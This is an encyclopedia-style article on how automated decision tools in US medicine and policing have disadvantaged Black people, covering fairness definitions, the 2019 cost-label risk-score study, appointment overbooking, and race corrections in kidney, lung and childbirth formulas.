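# Racial harms to Black people from automated decisions in medicine and policing, and the term "medical apartheid"

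## Disparity, bias and discrimination in automated decisions

Hospitals, police forces and courts use formulas, scores and computer models to help decide whom to treat first, whom to investigate and whom to hold before trial. Researchers and journalists have documented cases in which these tools gave Black people worse results than white people. Some of the tools explicitly adjust for race, while others never record race but produce unequal results because of the data they use. People disagree about whether these cases are faults that engineers can repair, discrimination in the legal sense, or the normal output of institutions that have long treated Black people worse. "Medical apartheid", which writers have used in several senses, is one of the strongest terms used in that disagreement.

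### Automated decision systems

An automated decision system is any formula, score or model whose output guides a decision about a person, whether or not it learns from data. Lawmakers have not agreed on a definition. Richardson (2022), in *Defining and Demystifying Automated Decision Systems*, proposed a narrow definition for laws that restrict government systems and a broad one, which explicitly lists formulas, for inquiries into those systems. A broad definition can cover too much. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Automated Decision-Making Systems* points to a New Jersey bill whose wording would probably cover the statistics behind automatic lane closures on a highway. Winters (2022), in *What's in a Name*, accepts that risk because a simple tool can be as harmful or inaccurate as a complex one.

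*Race in the Machine* (Bridges, 2024) cites a news report that one of Minnesota's largest health systems used an AI model to help plan discharges for tens of thousands of patients, few if any of whom knew about it. In policing, face recognition software compares a picture from a crime scene with stored photographs to suggest who the person might be, and Richardson notes that the software's reliability can determine whether officers have probable cause. The best-known example in the courts is COMPAS, which uses answers to a series of questions to score a person's risk of reoffending. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, many US states and localities use it to help decide bail, sentencing and parole.

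### From records to a decision

*Classification*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's (2023) textbook on fairness in machine learning, describes how a system learns to sort people. Developers start with training data, which are records of past cases. Each record pairs what someone knew about a person (age, diagnoses, earlier arrests) with an outcome, called the label. A learning algorithm searches for a rule that predicts the label from the other information. The rule then gives each new person a score, often an estimate of the probability of the outcome. Someone picks a threshold, and the system flags everyone who scores above it.

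Setting the threshold for flagging a person requires a judgement about how bad a missed case is compared with a false alarm, which the training data can't settle. Suppose a person has probability p of needing help, a missed case does harm m and a false alarm does harm f. Flagging that person makes sense when p × m is greater than (1 − p) × f, or equivalently when p is greater than f / (f + m). The threshold is therefore 0.5 if the two errors are equally bad, and 0.9 if a false alarm is nine times as bad as a missed case.

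A score does not have to come from training data. Body mass index is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres, and a clinic that treats everyone with an index above 30 as at risk of diabetes is using a score and a threshold. Barocas and colleagues note that the index overstates risk for tall people, so even a formula with two inputs can be systematically wrong for a group.

Many of the problems in learned systems come from their data. A sample can mirror the population exactly and still contain too few members of a minority for reliable results. When what matters is hard to observe, developers use a proxy, something they can measure instead. Law schools, for example, use admission test scores to estimate aptitude for law. Arrest records can serve as a proxy for crime, but arrests also depend on where officers patrol. Every proxy is imperfect, but proxies do the most harm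 when they are less accurate for one group than for another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an employer who asks applicants' former bosses how reliable they were. If those bosses forgave men's absences more readily than women's, a model trained on their references will also underrate women.

In this literature, "proxy" also means a trait, such as a ZIP code, that stands in for race. Deleting race from the data often achieves little because these proxies remain. Many features that each correlate only slightly with race can together identify it with high accuracy, so a model trained without the race column may make essentially the same predictions.

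### Error rates and calibration

In an invented example, a hospital scores 600 patients in each of two groups on their chance of returning as emergencies within a month. Every patient gets a score of either 60% or 20%, and the hospital flags those at 60%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged (score 60%), returned | 180 | 120 |
| Flagged (score 60%), did not return | 120 | 80 |
| Not flagged (score 20%), returned | 60 | 80 |
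| Not flagged (score 20%), did not return | 240 | 320 |
| False positive rate | 120 of 360 = 33% | 80 of 400 = 20% |
| False negative rate | 60 of 240 = 25% | 80 of 200 = 40% |
| Share who returned, among those scored 60% | 180 of 300 = 60% | 120 of 200 = 60% |
| Share who returned, among those scored 20% | 60 of 300 = 20% | 80 of 400 = 20% |

The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the system wrongly flags. The false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome whom it misses. A score is calibrated if people with the same score have the same rate of the outcome, whatever their group, and the last two rows show that this one is. Calibration describes sets of people, so a score of 60% does not identify which patients will come back.

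In both groups, 40% of flagged patients did not return (120 of 300 and 80 of 200). This figure is easy to confuse with the false positive rate, which is the share of all patients who did not return who had been flagged. The false positive rate differs between the groups.

Which group is worse off depends on what happens to the people flagged. If they get a nurse's visit, group B is worse off, because the hospital misses 40% of the patients in that group who will need one. If a court used the same numbers to decide whom to jail, group A would be worse off. The groups also differ in how often the outcome occurs, 40% in one and 33% in the other. When these base rates differ, even the best possible predictor will generally have unequal error rates. This problem is central to the dispute over criminal risk scores.

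All of these measures compare the score with the label. If the label is a poor proxy, a system can satisfy all of them and still treat the people it scores badly. Barocas and colleagues acknowledge this problem with error rates, and add that where people cannot agree on an adequate label, it may be right to stop using the method.

### Four claims that people run together

People often conflate four claims about these systems. The first is disparity, meaning that outcomes differ between groups. The second is bias, meaning that the system errs against a group. The third is discrimination, meaning that someone treated a person worse because of race. The fourth is that the cause is structural and lies in how institutions, laws and records work together.

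A hypothetical hospital illustrates the differences between disparity, bias and discrimination. It uses a score to choose patients for home nursing, and it selects 30 of every 100 white patients and 20 of every 100 Black patients. In one case, the Black patients are younger on average, fewer of them need a nurse, and a review finds that patients with the same needs have the same chance of selection whatever their race. This is a disparity without bias. In a second case, need is equal, but a software fault drops the records of one clinic whose patients are mostly Black, so their scores come out too low. The system is biased against Black patients, though nobody has treated anyone differently because of race. Engineers then repair the fault, but a gap remains because one prejudiced clerk understates what Black patients need. The clerk has discriminated, but no one else is causing the gap, and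 it closes when the clerk leaves.

Some of these claims can also be true without the others. If the gap had come from Black patients' sparser medical records, after decades in which their families saw doctors less often, the cause could be structural even if no one at the hospital were discriminating today.

The word "bias" blurs these distinctions because writers use it in different ways. Bridges uses it fairly narrowly, for systematic errors that unfairly advantage or disadvantage a group. Birhane (2026), in *Algorithmic Bias*, an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, reports a much wider usage that includes unjust, inaccurate and merely "disparate" outcomes. The entry also describes Friedman and Nissenbaum's 1996 scheme, which sorts bias by origin: social institutions, technical constraints, or the setting in which people use a system. Under that scheme, the dropped records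 are technical bias and the thin files are pre-existing bias. Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, criticizes the confusion of statistical notions of bias with misclassification errors, and argues that most definitions encode the interests of the decision-maker and neglect those of the disadvantaged group. Birhane writes that some Black feminist scholars object to the term itself because it is so abstract that it makes the harm look accidental.

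The economists Bohren, Hull and Imas (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination*, try to clarify the differences by imagining three researchers who study whether doctors discriminate when they recommend screening for bowel cancer. A nurse practitioner writes up each patient's history, and the doctor reads the file and decides whether to recommend screening. The first researcher gives white and Black patients identical files and finds that doctors recommend screening slightly less often to the white patients. The second gives white and Black patients identical histories to tell the nurse. Nurses record the white patients' histories in more serious language, and doctors recommend screening slightly more often to the white patients. The third tests everyone for cancer afterwards and compares patients with the same result. Among these patients, doctors recommended screening much more often to the white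 patients, largely because Black patients less often know their family's history of cancer.

The three disagree about who counts as equally qualified, and none of them has made a mistake. Under the paper's definitions, a researcher must choose what counts as a qualification. Let s be the contents of the file and q the chosen qualification. Direct discrimination exists when the doctor's rule treats people with the same s differently by race. Total discrimination exists when people of different races with the same q have different chances of a given decision. The systemic part is the gap that would remain if the doctor applied a single rule to the files as they stand. This part is zero by definition if q equals s, while every raw disparity counts as discrimination if q is a constant. A study that finds "no discrimination" after adjusting for everything in the file has therefore tested only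 for direct discrimination, the narrowest form.

A narrow definition of discrimination, which compares only people with similar records, can miss most of a racial disparity. Bohren and colleagues asked hiring managers to rate three sets of résumés. The first had distinctively white names, the second had distinctively Black names and equivalent work histories, and the third had Black names and the weaker histories that earlier hiring discrimination, at the level an audit study measured in 2003, would produce. The white-named résumés were rated about a fifth of a standard deviation higher than the third set. When histories were equivalent, the gap was small and statistically insignificant, so nearly all of the difference came through the work history, even though the researchers had told the managers how the weaker histories arose. The experiment studied human judges in hiring, and its proportions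 may not hold in a hospital or a court. It does show that decisions can look almost even-handed when people with similar records are compared, even though the records themselves reflect earlier discrimination. Theories of structural racism make broader claims about laws and institutions as a whole.

### Race as a social category

Researchers in this field mostly treat race as a social category. *Rethinking Race and Ethnicity in Biomedical Research* (2025), from the US National Academies, describes it as a sociopolitical construct without a genetic basis. Human genetic variation is continuous and overlaps across racial groups. Sickle cell trait, for example, which Americans often associate with Black people, follows the historical distribution of malaria. Race still correlates with health because it correlates with income, living conditions and exposure to discrimination. It is therefore useful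 for detecting unequal treatment but a poor substitute for measuring biology. The National Academies report no consensus on whether doctors should use race in medical decisions.

The social view of race also complicates the measurement of discrimination. If a bank refuses a Black applicant and approves a white one with a higher income, an analyst can adjust for income and find equal treatment. Some philosophers reply that low income is part of being Black in America, so the adjustment removes part of what the analyst is studying. Others think researchers can test signals of race, such as a name, on their own.

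"Racial" means only that a difference follows racial lines, and it could disadvantage any group. "Anti-Black" means more specifically that the burden falls on Black people, and usually also that it draws on beliefs or practices directed at them in particular. For example, Bridges writes that most American medical schools still teach race as a genetic fact, which leaves many physicians believing that Black people carry genes that make them get sick more often and die sooner. A physician can act on that belief without hostility. Comparing white patients with all other patients could not establish an anti-Black harm, because the result might average a large effect on one group with no effect on another.

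Most of the evidence comes from the United States. Federal research grants there require investigators to track enrolment by official racial categories, which gives researchers figures to compare. The National Academies describe those categories as unique to the country, so findings based on them do not transfer directly to places that classify people or organise their hospitals, police and courts differently.

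## Health spending used as a measure of illness

Many American health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. These programmes are expensive, so hospitals and insurers use commercial software to score patients and select those with the greatest needs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, published by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues in October 2019, showed that one widely used score ranked Black patients below equally sick white patients. The score did not use race. Its developers had trained it to predict spending, which it did accurately, but hospitals were using it as a measure of illness.

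### Equal scores and unequal illness

Outside researchers can rarely examine how a commercial score works, but Obermeyer and colleagues had the scores from a large academic hospital, the data that went into them, and the patients' later medical records. Using records from 2013 to 2015, they compared 6,079 patients who described themselves as Black with 43,539 who described themselves only as white. All the patients had insurance.

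The hospital scored its patients for each enrolment period and automatically identified anyone above the 97th percentile for the programme. It referred anyone above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctor, who saw further information about the patient and considered whether the programme would help.

The researchers compared how ill patients with the same score turned out to be. They defined a score R as unbiased if E[H | R, Black] = E[H | R, white], where H is a patient's health in the year the score covers and E is an average. This is the calibration test, with actual health in place of the label. The score failed this test. At the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients averaged 3.8.

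A count of conditions includes only those that doctors have diagnosed. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) lists underdiagnosis as a common fault of medical data, and also notes that policing patterns skew crime data against Black Americans. To avoid relying on diagnoses alone, Obermeyer and colleagues also looked at blood pressure readings and laboratory results. At equal scores, Black patients had worse hypertension, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. Based on earlier research, the difference in long-term blood sugar alone implied a 30% difference in mortality.

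The most quoted result comes from a simulation. Black patients made up 17.7% of those above the automatic cut-off. The researchers repeatedly replaced a healthier white patient just above the cut-off with a sicker Black patient just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share to 46.5%. That figure is not a forecast of what a repaired score would do, because the swaps relied on how many conditions patients turned out to have, which could not be known in advance. The best of the models the researchers trained reached 26.7%.

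Black patients were much sicker than white patients, with an average of 1.9 active conditions against 1.2. Their average score was only slightly higher. They made up about 12% of the sample and nearly 18% of those above the cut-off, but these extra places were far fewer than the difference in illness warranted. Comparing only selection rates would have missed this problem and might have suggested that the score favoured Black patients.

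### How an accurate cost forecast ranks the sick too low

The model used one year of insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs. It was trained to predict each patient's total medical spending in the following year, and did so about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, spending in that following year was $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients.

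Health spending understated how ill Black patients were, because they had lower costs than equally ill white patients. Among people with the same number of chronic conditions, the difference averaged $1,801 a year. Black patients had less surgery and saw fewer specialists, but had higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons without measuring how much each contributes. Poorer patients may struggle with transport, childcare or time off work even when insured. Black patients have less trust in the health system on average, and doctors perceive them differently. In one trial the paper cites, Black patients took up more preventive care when researchers randomly assigned them a Black doctor.

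Patients with the same score cost about the same to treat, whatever their race, but Black patients cost less than white patients who are equally ill. A Black patient therefore has to be sicker than a white patient to get the same score. A more accurate forecast of cost would not have removed this bias.

Two invented patients, one white and one Black, both have diabetes, hypertension, kidney disease and heart failure. The white patient sees specialists regularly, and the model predicts that she will cost $12,000 next year. The Black patient finds it hard to get time off work and sees specialists less often, so the model predicts $10,200. The hospital enrols everyone above $11,000, so only the white patient gets a nurse. A year later the bills come to exactly $12,000 and $10,200, so anyone checking the predictions against spending finds no error.

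If each additional condition added $1,800 a year, the Black patient would reach a score of $12,000 only after developing a fifth condition. At that score, white patients would have four conditions and Black patients would have five, which is close to the gap the researchers found at the real cut-off. If the hospital instead enrolled everyone with at least four conditions, both women would get in.

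Leaving out race could not prevent this, because the Black patient's claims already showed fewer visits and smaller bills. Adding race would not have helped either, since a model built to predict spending would use it to predict spending more accurately.

### Changing the label

Developers had reasons to use cost as the label. The programmes exist partly to save money, and insurers already hold complete records of spending. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten widely used risk scores, it judged them by how well they predicted cost. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*, published in 2026, argues that cost would have passed a conventional validity check because it reliably measures how much care people use, which is different from how much they need.

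Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the label. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model ranked highest.

| Label | Black share of the group | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
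| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

Predicting chronic conditions instead of total costs nearly doubled the share of selected patients who were Black. The selected patients also accounted for less of the hospital's total spending, which matters to a buyer who wants to find the most expensive patients. But care management works mainly by preventing the crises that put people in hospital, and the patients selected by each model accounted for almost the same share of those avoidable costs. Switching would therefore have reduced the programme's potential savings very little.

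Doctors had a say in who joined, so in principle they could have corrected for the score. The patients who enrolled were 19.2% Black. Picking patients at random from those with the same scores would have given 18.3%, a difference that was not statistically significant in the paper's test. Picking those with the worst predicted health at each score level would have given 26.9%.

The researchers contacted the manufacturer only after finishing their analysis. The company repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients across the country and found the same pattern. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. The researchers and the company then kept the inputs and the training method but replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. This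 test used stored records, so it shows how patients' rankings would change but does not measure any change in their care. The new label also did not address the reasons Black patients' care had cost less.

### What the vendor, regulators and hospitals did

The paper did not name the product, but press reports identified it as Impact Pro, sold by Optum, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group. On 25 October 2019, New York's financial services and health departments wrote to UnitedHealth's chief executive. According to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*, the regulators called the results unlawful in the state "whether intentional or not". Government Technology reported that they told the company to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it. It is unclear how the inquiry ended. Park (2019) reported in *Booker calls on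 CMS, UnitedHealth, BCBS & more to address bias* that in December Senators Cory Booker and Ron Wyden asked two federal agencies and five large insurers what they were doing about biased algorithms.

Optum cooperated on the repair but disputed the study's conclusion. A news report archived in the AI Incident Database quotes the company thanking the researchers but calling their conclusion "misleading", because hospitals were supposed to consider the score alongside many other things, above all the doctor's judgement. In Fierce Healthcare, the industry analyst Cynthia Burghard similarly questioned whether the fault lay in the tool or in how one medical centre had used it. The enrolment figures weaken this defence, at least for the hospital in the study, where doctors had additional information and the racial make-up of the programme barely changed. A 2020 investigation by the health news site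 STAT, quoted in the newsletter ConvergenceRI, found the same kind of bias in several algorithms at hospitals across the country.

There seems to be no public count of how many tools still use cost as their label. The usual figure for the size of the industry, about 200 million Americans scored each year, is a 2019 estimate for commercial risk scores of this kind in general, and it does not show how many tools have since changed their label. A 2026 review, *Advancing health equity in proactive health management*, reports that researchers often still measure health by spending or by the number of visits.

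Recent work has focused on detecting biased labels before they are used. A 2025 study, *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, tested a method called AEquity on health care claims. AEquity could identify which of three candidate labels produced the least bias from a racially balanced sample of 1,024 records, about 3% of those available. *AI and the Reproduction of Health Inequity*, from 2026, proposes that developers and hospitals use claims linked to clinical records to check what a label measures, and for whom, before deployment. That check would have exposed the 2019 problem, but it requires data on illness as well as spending.

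In *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (November 2026), Modenesi, Chen and colleagues used the synthetic records that Obermeyer's team had released, which imitate the originals without reproducing any patient. They converted the commercial score into a forecast of chronic conditions and sorted patients into groups with similar medical histories. The forecast looked accurate overall, with 1.35 conditions predicted and 1.36 observed. But it was 0.78 conditions too low in a group of patients with hypertension and many earlier illnesses, and too high in the healthier groups.

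That group contained 49% of the Black patients' records and 33% of the white patients'. Part of the racial gap therefore arose because the score underestimated illness in very sick patients of both races, and Black patients were more often very sick. The rest of the gap was between patients with similar histories. Within the hypertension group, the forecast fell short by 0.61 more conditions for Black patients than for white patients. Changing the label from cost to chronic conditions in otherwise identical models narrowed the overall gap by 0.47 conditions, to 0.13. The data are synthetic, so the exact sizes may not hold for real patients, but the results support the original explanation and suggest that a better label may not remove the whole gap.

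### Overbooked appointments

Changing the label an algorithm predicts does not help when the label already measures the right thing. Some clinics use machine learning to predict which patients will miss appointments, then book two patients into the same slot to avoid losing time. Past attendance records directly measure the outcome these clinics want to predict. *Overbooked and Overlooked* (Samorani, Harris and colleagues, 2019) showed that this kind of scheduling can still place a heavier burden on Black patients.

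The software first estimates each patient's chance of attending. It then searches for the schedule with the lowest weighted sum of patients' waiting time, the doctor's idle time and the doctor's overtime. If the clinic books two patients into the same slot and each has a 90% chance of attending, both will turn up 81% of the time and one will have to wait. If each has a 60% chance, this happens only 36% of the time. This schedule therefore double-books the patients who seem least likely to come, or puts them just after a double-booked slot, where delays from that slot carry over.

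Double-booking works well for the clinic but badly for a patient who turns up for a doubled slot. If the other patient has a 60% chance of attending and either is equally likely to go first, she has a 30% chance of waiting for a whole extra appointment. She faces this wait because people with similar records missed their appointments. Someone booked alone at the start of the day doesn't wait.

Samorani and colleagues studied a large specialty clinic whose Black patients had a higher predicted chance of missing appointments. Jercich reported in Healthcare IT News that the data covered about 40,000 appointments on the East Coast. Standard scheduling made Black patients wait about 30% longer than other patients. Shannon Harris, one of the researchers, said in the study's press release that Black patients were being penalized for socioeconomic problems outside their control, such as poor transport.

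Shanklin, Samorani and colleagues (2022) compared four remedies in *Ethical Redress of Racial Inequities in AI*. The last column of the table shows how much worse each schedule was than the standard one on the clinic's measure of cost.

| Scheduling method | Extra waiting for Black patients | Loss of efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | About 30% | None |
| Assume that everyone is equally likely to attend | None | 14% |
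| Predict attendance without socioeconomic data | 10% | 4% |
| Minimise waiting for the individuals expected to wait longest | 8% | 4% |
| Minimise waiting for the racial group expected to wait longest | Not statistically significant | 1% |

Removing data such as ZIP code and employment left a third of the gap in place, because a patient's history of missed appointments also correlates with race. The most effective remedy kept the same predictions but changed what the scheduler minimised, and it had to use race explicitly. Shanklin and colleagues argue that ignoring race would preserve the existing disadvantage, though they acknowledge that some clinics will be reluctant to use it.

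*Bringing Precision to Pediatric Care*, a 2025 study of a children's no-show model that draws on patients' demographic data, recommends predictive double booking to avoid disruption and cut costs. Other health systems use the same kind of prediction to decide whom to help. In a 2022 trial at MetroHealth, a safety-net system in Ohio, schedulers phoned patients and offered transport or a remote appointment to those who said they would have trouble getting there. TechTarget reported that Black patients who received calls had no-show rates 36% lower than those who did not.

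## Race as an input to medical formulas

The appointment schedule that closed the gap in waiting times had to take race into account. Many medical formulas have done so for decades, often to Black patients' disadvantage. A race correction is a term in such a formula that changes the result based on the patient's recorded race. *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed* (Adibi and Sadatsafavi, 2026) cites a count of at least 42 clinical calculators that use race or ethnicity.

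Both sides of the debate over race corrections cite *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2020), in which Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones reviewed their use in cardiology, obstetrics, kidney medicine and other fields. They warned that many of these formulas "may direct more attention or resources to white patients", and wanted doctors to ask whether a plausible causal mechanism justified each correction. The economist Charles Manski, who disagrees with them, quotes the warning in *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021).

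### Kidney function

Kidneys clear creatinine, a waste product that comes mostly from muscle, so a high level in the blood suggests that they are failing. The usual measure of kidney function is the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the volume the kidneys filter each minute, scaled to a standard body size. Measuring GFR directly requires infusing a chemical and tracking how fast it leaves in the urine, so doctors usually estimate it from creatinine. An estimate below 60 suggests chronic kidney disease.

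Until 2021 the most common equation in the United States was one that the Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration (CKD-EPI) published in 2009. The federal kidney institute sets it out in NIDDK's *Previous eGFR Equations for Reference*:

eGFR = 141 × min(S/κ, 1)^α × max(S/κ, 1)^(−1.209) × 0.993^age × 1.018 [if female] × 1.159 [if Black]

S is the creatinine level in mg/dL. For men, κ is 0.9 and α is −0.411.

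For a man of 50 with a creatinine level of 3.5, S/κ is 3.89. The "min" term equals 1 and the "max" term equals 3.89^(−1.209), or 0.1936. The age term is 0.7038, so the result is 141 × 0.1936 × 0.7038, or 19.2. If his record describes him as Black, the last term raises the result to 22.3.

American patients begin to build up waiting time for a kidney transplant once their GFR falls to 20, according to *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease*. This man's wait therefore starts now if his record describes him as white. If it describes him as Black, the multiplier delays the start by about 16 months, assuming his unadjusted score falls by 2 points a year.

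The multiplier came from a regression. *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation* describes how the equation's developers pooled ten studies of people with directly measured GFR and looked for variables that predicted it. At the same age, sex and creatinine level, Black participants had a measured GFR about 16% higher on average. According to *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients*, investigators suggested that Black people had more muscle and so produced more creatinine. This explanation was a conjecture, and the equation contains no measure of muscle. Laboratories then applied the same 16% to every patient recorded as Black, regardless of build.

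The multiplier affected diagnosis as well as transplants. *Prevalence of Chronic Kidney Disease Among Black Individuals in the US* estimated that simply deleting it would class another 981,038 Black adults as having chronic kidney disease and raise the rate from 5.8% to 10.4%.

### The 2021 equation

In 2021, a task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended a different solution, an equation that researchers had refitted to the pooled data without race. The new curve falls between the two old ones, so it lowers estimates for Black patients and slightly raises them for everyone else. The table shows the results for the same man at two creatinine levels.

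| | 2009 equation, not Black | 2009 equation, Black | 2021 equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creatinine 3.5 | 19.2 | 22.3 | 20.4 |
| Creatinine 3.6 | 18.6 | 21.5 | 19.7 |
| Creatinine at which the score reaches 20 | 3.4 | 3.8 | 3.6 |

At 3.5 he still misses the threshold under the new equation, but he reaches it sooner than he would have with the multiplier.

The multiplier delayed treatment, but it may not have made the estimates less accurate. In the data used to derive it, it brought Black participants' estimates closer to their measured GFR on average. The review *CYSTATIN C* reports that the 2021 equation tends to underestimate GFR in Black people and slightly overestimate it in others. Some of the improvement in Black patients' access to transplants may therefore come from this underestimation.

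The American average may not hold outside the United States. An English study, *Test accuracy of glomerular filtration rate estimation with creatinine and cystatin C*, found the 2021 creatinine equation less accurate in Black patients than in white patients. It also found that removing the race term from the older equations did not significantly reduce their accuracy in Black patients. Europe's federation of clinical laboratories still supports the 2009 equation, without the race term.

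A second blood test, which measures the protein cystatin C, avoids much of this problem. The kidneys also filter cystatin C, but its level depends less on muscle. *New creatinine- and cystatin C-based equations to estimate GFR*, which introduced the 2021 equations, found that race-free equations using both substances were more accurate than those using either alone, and had smaller differences between Black and non-Black participants. In a later meta-analysis, *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US*, equations using both had the same average error in the two groups, 1.8 points, although the figure for Black participants was much less certain. Laboratories measure cystatin C less often than creatinine.

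*From Equation to Equity* (McGovern, 2026) reports that health systems have adopted the new equations unevenly, and researchers have found language models repeating the old race-adjusted versions.

### Restoring lost waiting time

In June 2022 the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the national rules for transplants, required race-neutral estimates of kidney function for new registrations. This did not help Black patients already on the list, whose waiting time had started too late. HRSA's *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race-inclusive eGFR calculations* describes the remedy, which took effect on 5 January 2023. Hospitals had to find the Black candidates on their lists whose waiting time the old formula had delayed, and backdate it.

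BlackDoctor.pro's *Correcting Race-Based Kidney Equations Led to More Kidney Transplants for Black Candidates* gives the latest national count, 21,119 Black candidates who had regained waiting time by June 2025. They regained a median of 1.7 years and a total of about 51,000 years. The mean was therefore about 2.4 years, so some people had lost far more than the median.

Khazanchi and colleagues studied 181,314 transplant candidates and found that the transplant rate among Black patients rose after the OPTN began backdating Black kidney candidates' waiting times, according to HealthDay's *Wait Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants* (2026). HCPLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time, Increased Transplants for Black Kidney Candidates* reports an increase of 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings. Pranav Garimella, chief medical officer of the American Kidney Fund, told HCPLive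 that other groups did not receive fewer transplants as a result. A before-and-after comparison cannot fully separate the effect of backdating from that of other changes at about the same time, including the ban on race-based estimates of kidney function six months earlier.

Garimella also said that the improvement had levelled off because the policy was meant to make up for past harm and has now largely done so. Some patients never received the extra time. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* identified 274 eligible Black patients at one hospital, of whom only 109 received it. For 104 others, the hospital lacked the old laboratory results needed to prove when they would have qualified. Nine of the 274 had died.

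Backdating also helps only people who reached the transplant list. A patient whose doctor saw a reassuring score and never referred him has no starting date to correct. AONL's *Health systems remove race from clinical algorithms* reports that 721 patients joined or moved up the transplant list after health systems around Philadelphia adopted a race-free kidney equation.

### Lung function

A spirometer measures how much air a person can blow out, including how much in the first second. Taller people can blow out more, so doctors compare the reading with the value expected for a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. Race-specific references lower that expected value for Black patients.

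The idea that Black people have weaker lungs goes back at least to the nineteenth century, when Samuel Cartwright, a pro-slavery plantation physician, reported a "deficiency" of 20%. The modern correction dates from 1974, when Rossiter and Weill studied asbestos workers and proposed a fixed factor of 1.132 between white and Black norms. They attributed the difference to body proportions, which would make it harmless. But if some of it comes from polluted air or dangerous work, a reference that treats it as normal hides lung damage.

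Suppose a healthy white man of a certain age and height is expected to blow out 4.0 litres of air, and a healthy Black man of the same age and height is expected to blow out 3.5. A Black man of that age and height who blows out 3.0 litres scores 75% against the white reference and 86% against the Black one. A clinic that investigates anyone below 80% would not investigate him if it used the Black reference.

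The main American and European respiratory societies recommended race-specific references from 2005. They now recommend a single reference for everyone, GLI-Global, which researchers built in 2022 by giving four racial groups equal weight. Adibi and Sadatsafavi point out that this average has an assumption built into it too. They define the assumed share of the racial gap that comes from harmful social and environmental exposures as

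φ = (averaged value − Black value) / (white value − Black value)

and estimate it at 0.62 for Black adults in a national survey. In the example, the averaged reference would be 3.81 litres, and the man would score 79%. Adibi and Sadatsafavi cite research, some of it their own, that attributes only 26.3% of the gap to social conditions. Such research can count only the conditions that a survey covers, so the true share could be higher.

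Better evidence for dropping the correction comes from a 2012 study by Burney and Hooper, which found that people with the same raw lung volume had the same risk of death whether they were Black or white. A low reading is therefore as serious in a Black patient as in a white one, and a score that is adjusted upward for race understates a Black patient's risk of death.

Comparisons of overall predictive accuracy are less useful. Adibi and Sadatsafavi tested an absurd reference that sets the same expected volume for everyone, regardless of age or height. It predicted death within ten years much better than either real reference, presumably because old people have low volumes and are more likely to die.

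The adjustment has also protected Black workers. A 1978 federal rule on cotton dust required a race correction to lung test results so that employers would not reject Black applicants for low readings. Firefighters and commercial drivers may have to pass the same test today. Removing the correction makes it harder for Black applicants to pass, but it can make it easier for sick Black workers to qualify for disability payments.

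### Childbirth and the NFL settlement

A woman who has had a caesarean can often attempt a vaginal birth next time. An American calculator from 2007 estimated her chance of success, and lowered the estimate if her record described her as Black or Hispanic. It applied a difference between groups in past births to each individual woman. A low estimate could lead doctors to discourage her from trying, and so expose her to the risks of repeat surgery. In 2021, the calculator's developers replaced it with a version that drops race and ethnicity and adds treatment for chronic high blood pressure.

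Changing the calculator may not change the advice women get about labour after a caesarean. The Digital Medicine Society's *De-implementing racial bias in healthcare* reports that when New York hospitals reviewed the calculator, they found that staff hardly used it. But race often influenced how those staff counselled women.

The National Football League's concussion settlement paid retired players whose test scores showed dementia. Examiners could compare those scores with norms that were lower for Black men, on the assumption that they had started with lower cognitive ability. Under those norms, a Black player had to score lower than a white player to show the same decline and qualify for payment. Two Black former players, Kevin Henry and Najeh Davenport, sued in 2020. In 2022 a federal judge approved race-neutral norms and the rescoring of earlier tests.

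### The case for keeping race

Manski accepts that race is a crude category, but argues that removing it from risk scores would harm patients of all races. Manski, Mullahy and Venkataramani (2022), in *Using Measures of Race to Make Clinical Predictions*, give a proof. A clinician has to choose treatment A or B for patients who share the same characteristics x, such as age and blood pressure, but differ in race, z. Let U_z(A) be the average benefit of treatment A to patients of race z, and let E be the average across races. Then

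E[max(U_z(A), U_z(B))] ≥ max(E[U_z(A)], E[U_z(B)])

The right-hand side is the best average benefit from giving everyone with the same x the same treatment, and the left-hand side is the best average benefit when the treatment can also depend on race. A clinician who knows a patient's race can still treat everyone with the same x alike, so knowing race can't lower the best average benefit. It raises the average whenever the best treatment for people with the same x differs by race.

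For example, suppose a drug is worth taking when the risk of heart disease is above 7.5%. Two racial groups of equal size have the same values for every input except race, but their risks are 9% and 5%. A score that omits race gives everyone 7%, so the higher-risk group misses a drug worth taking. If the risks were 10% and 6%, everyone would score 8%, and the lower-risk group would take a drug that does them more harm than good.

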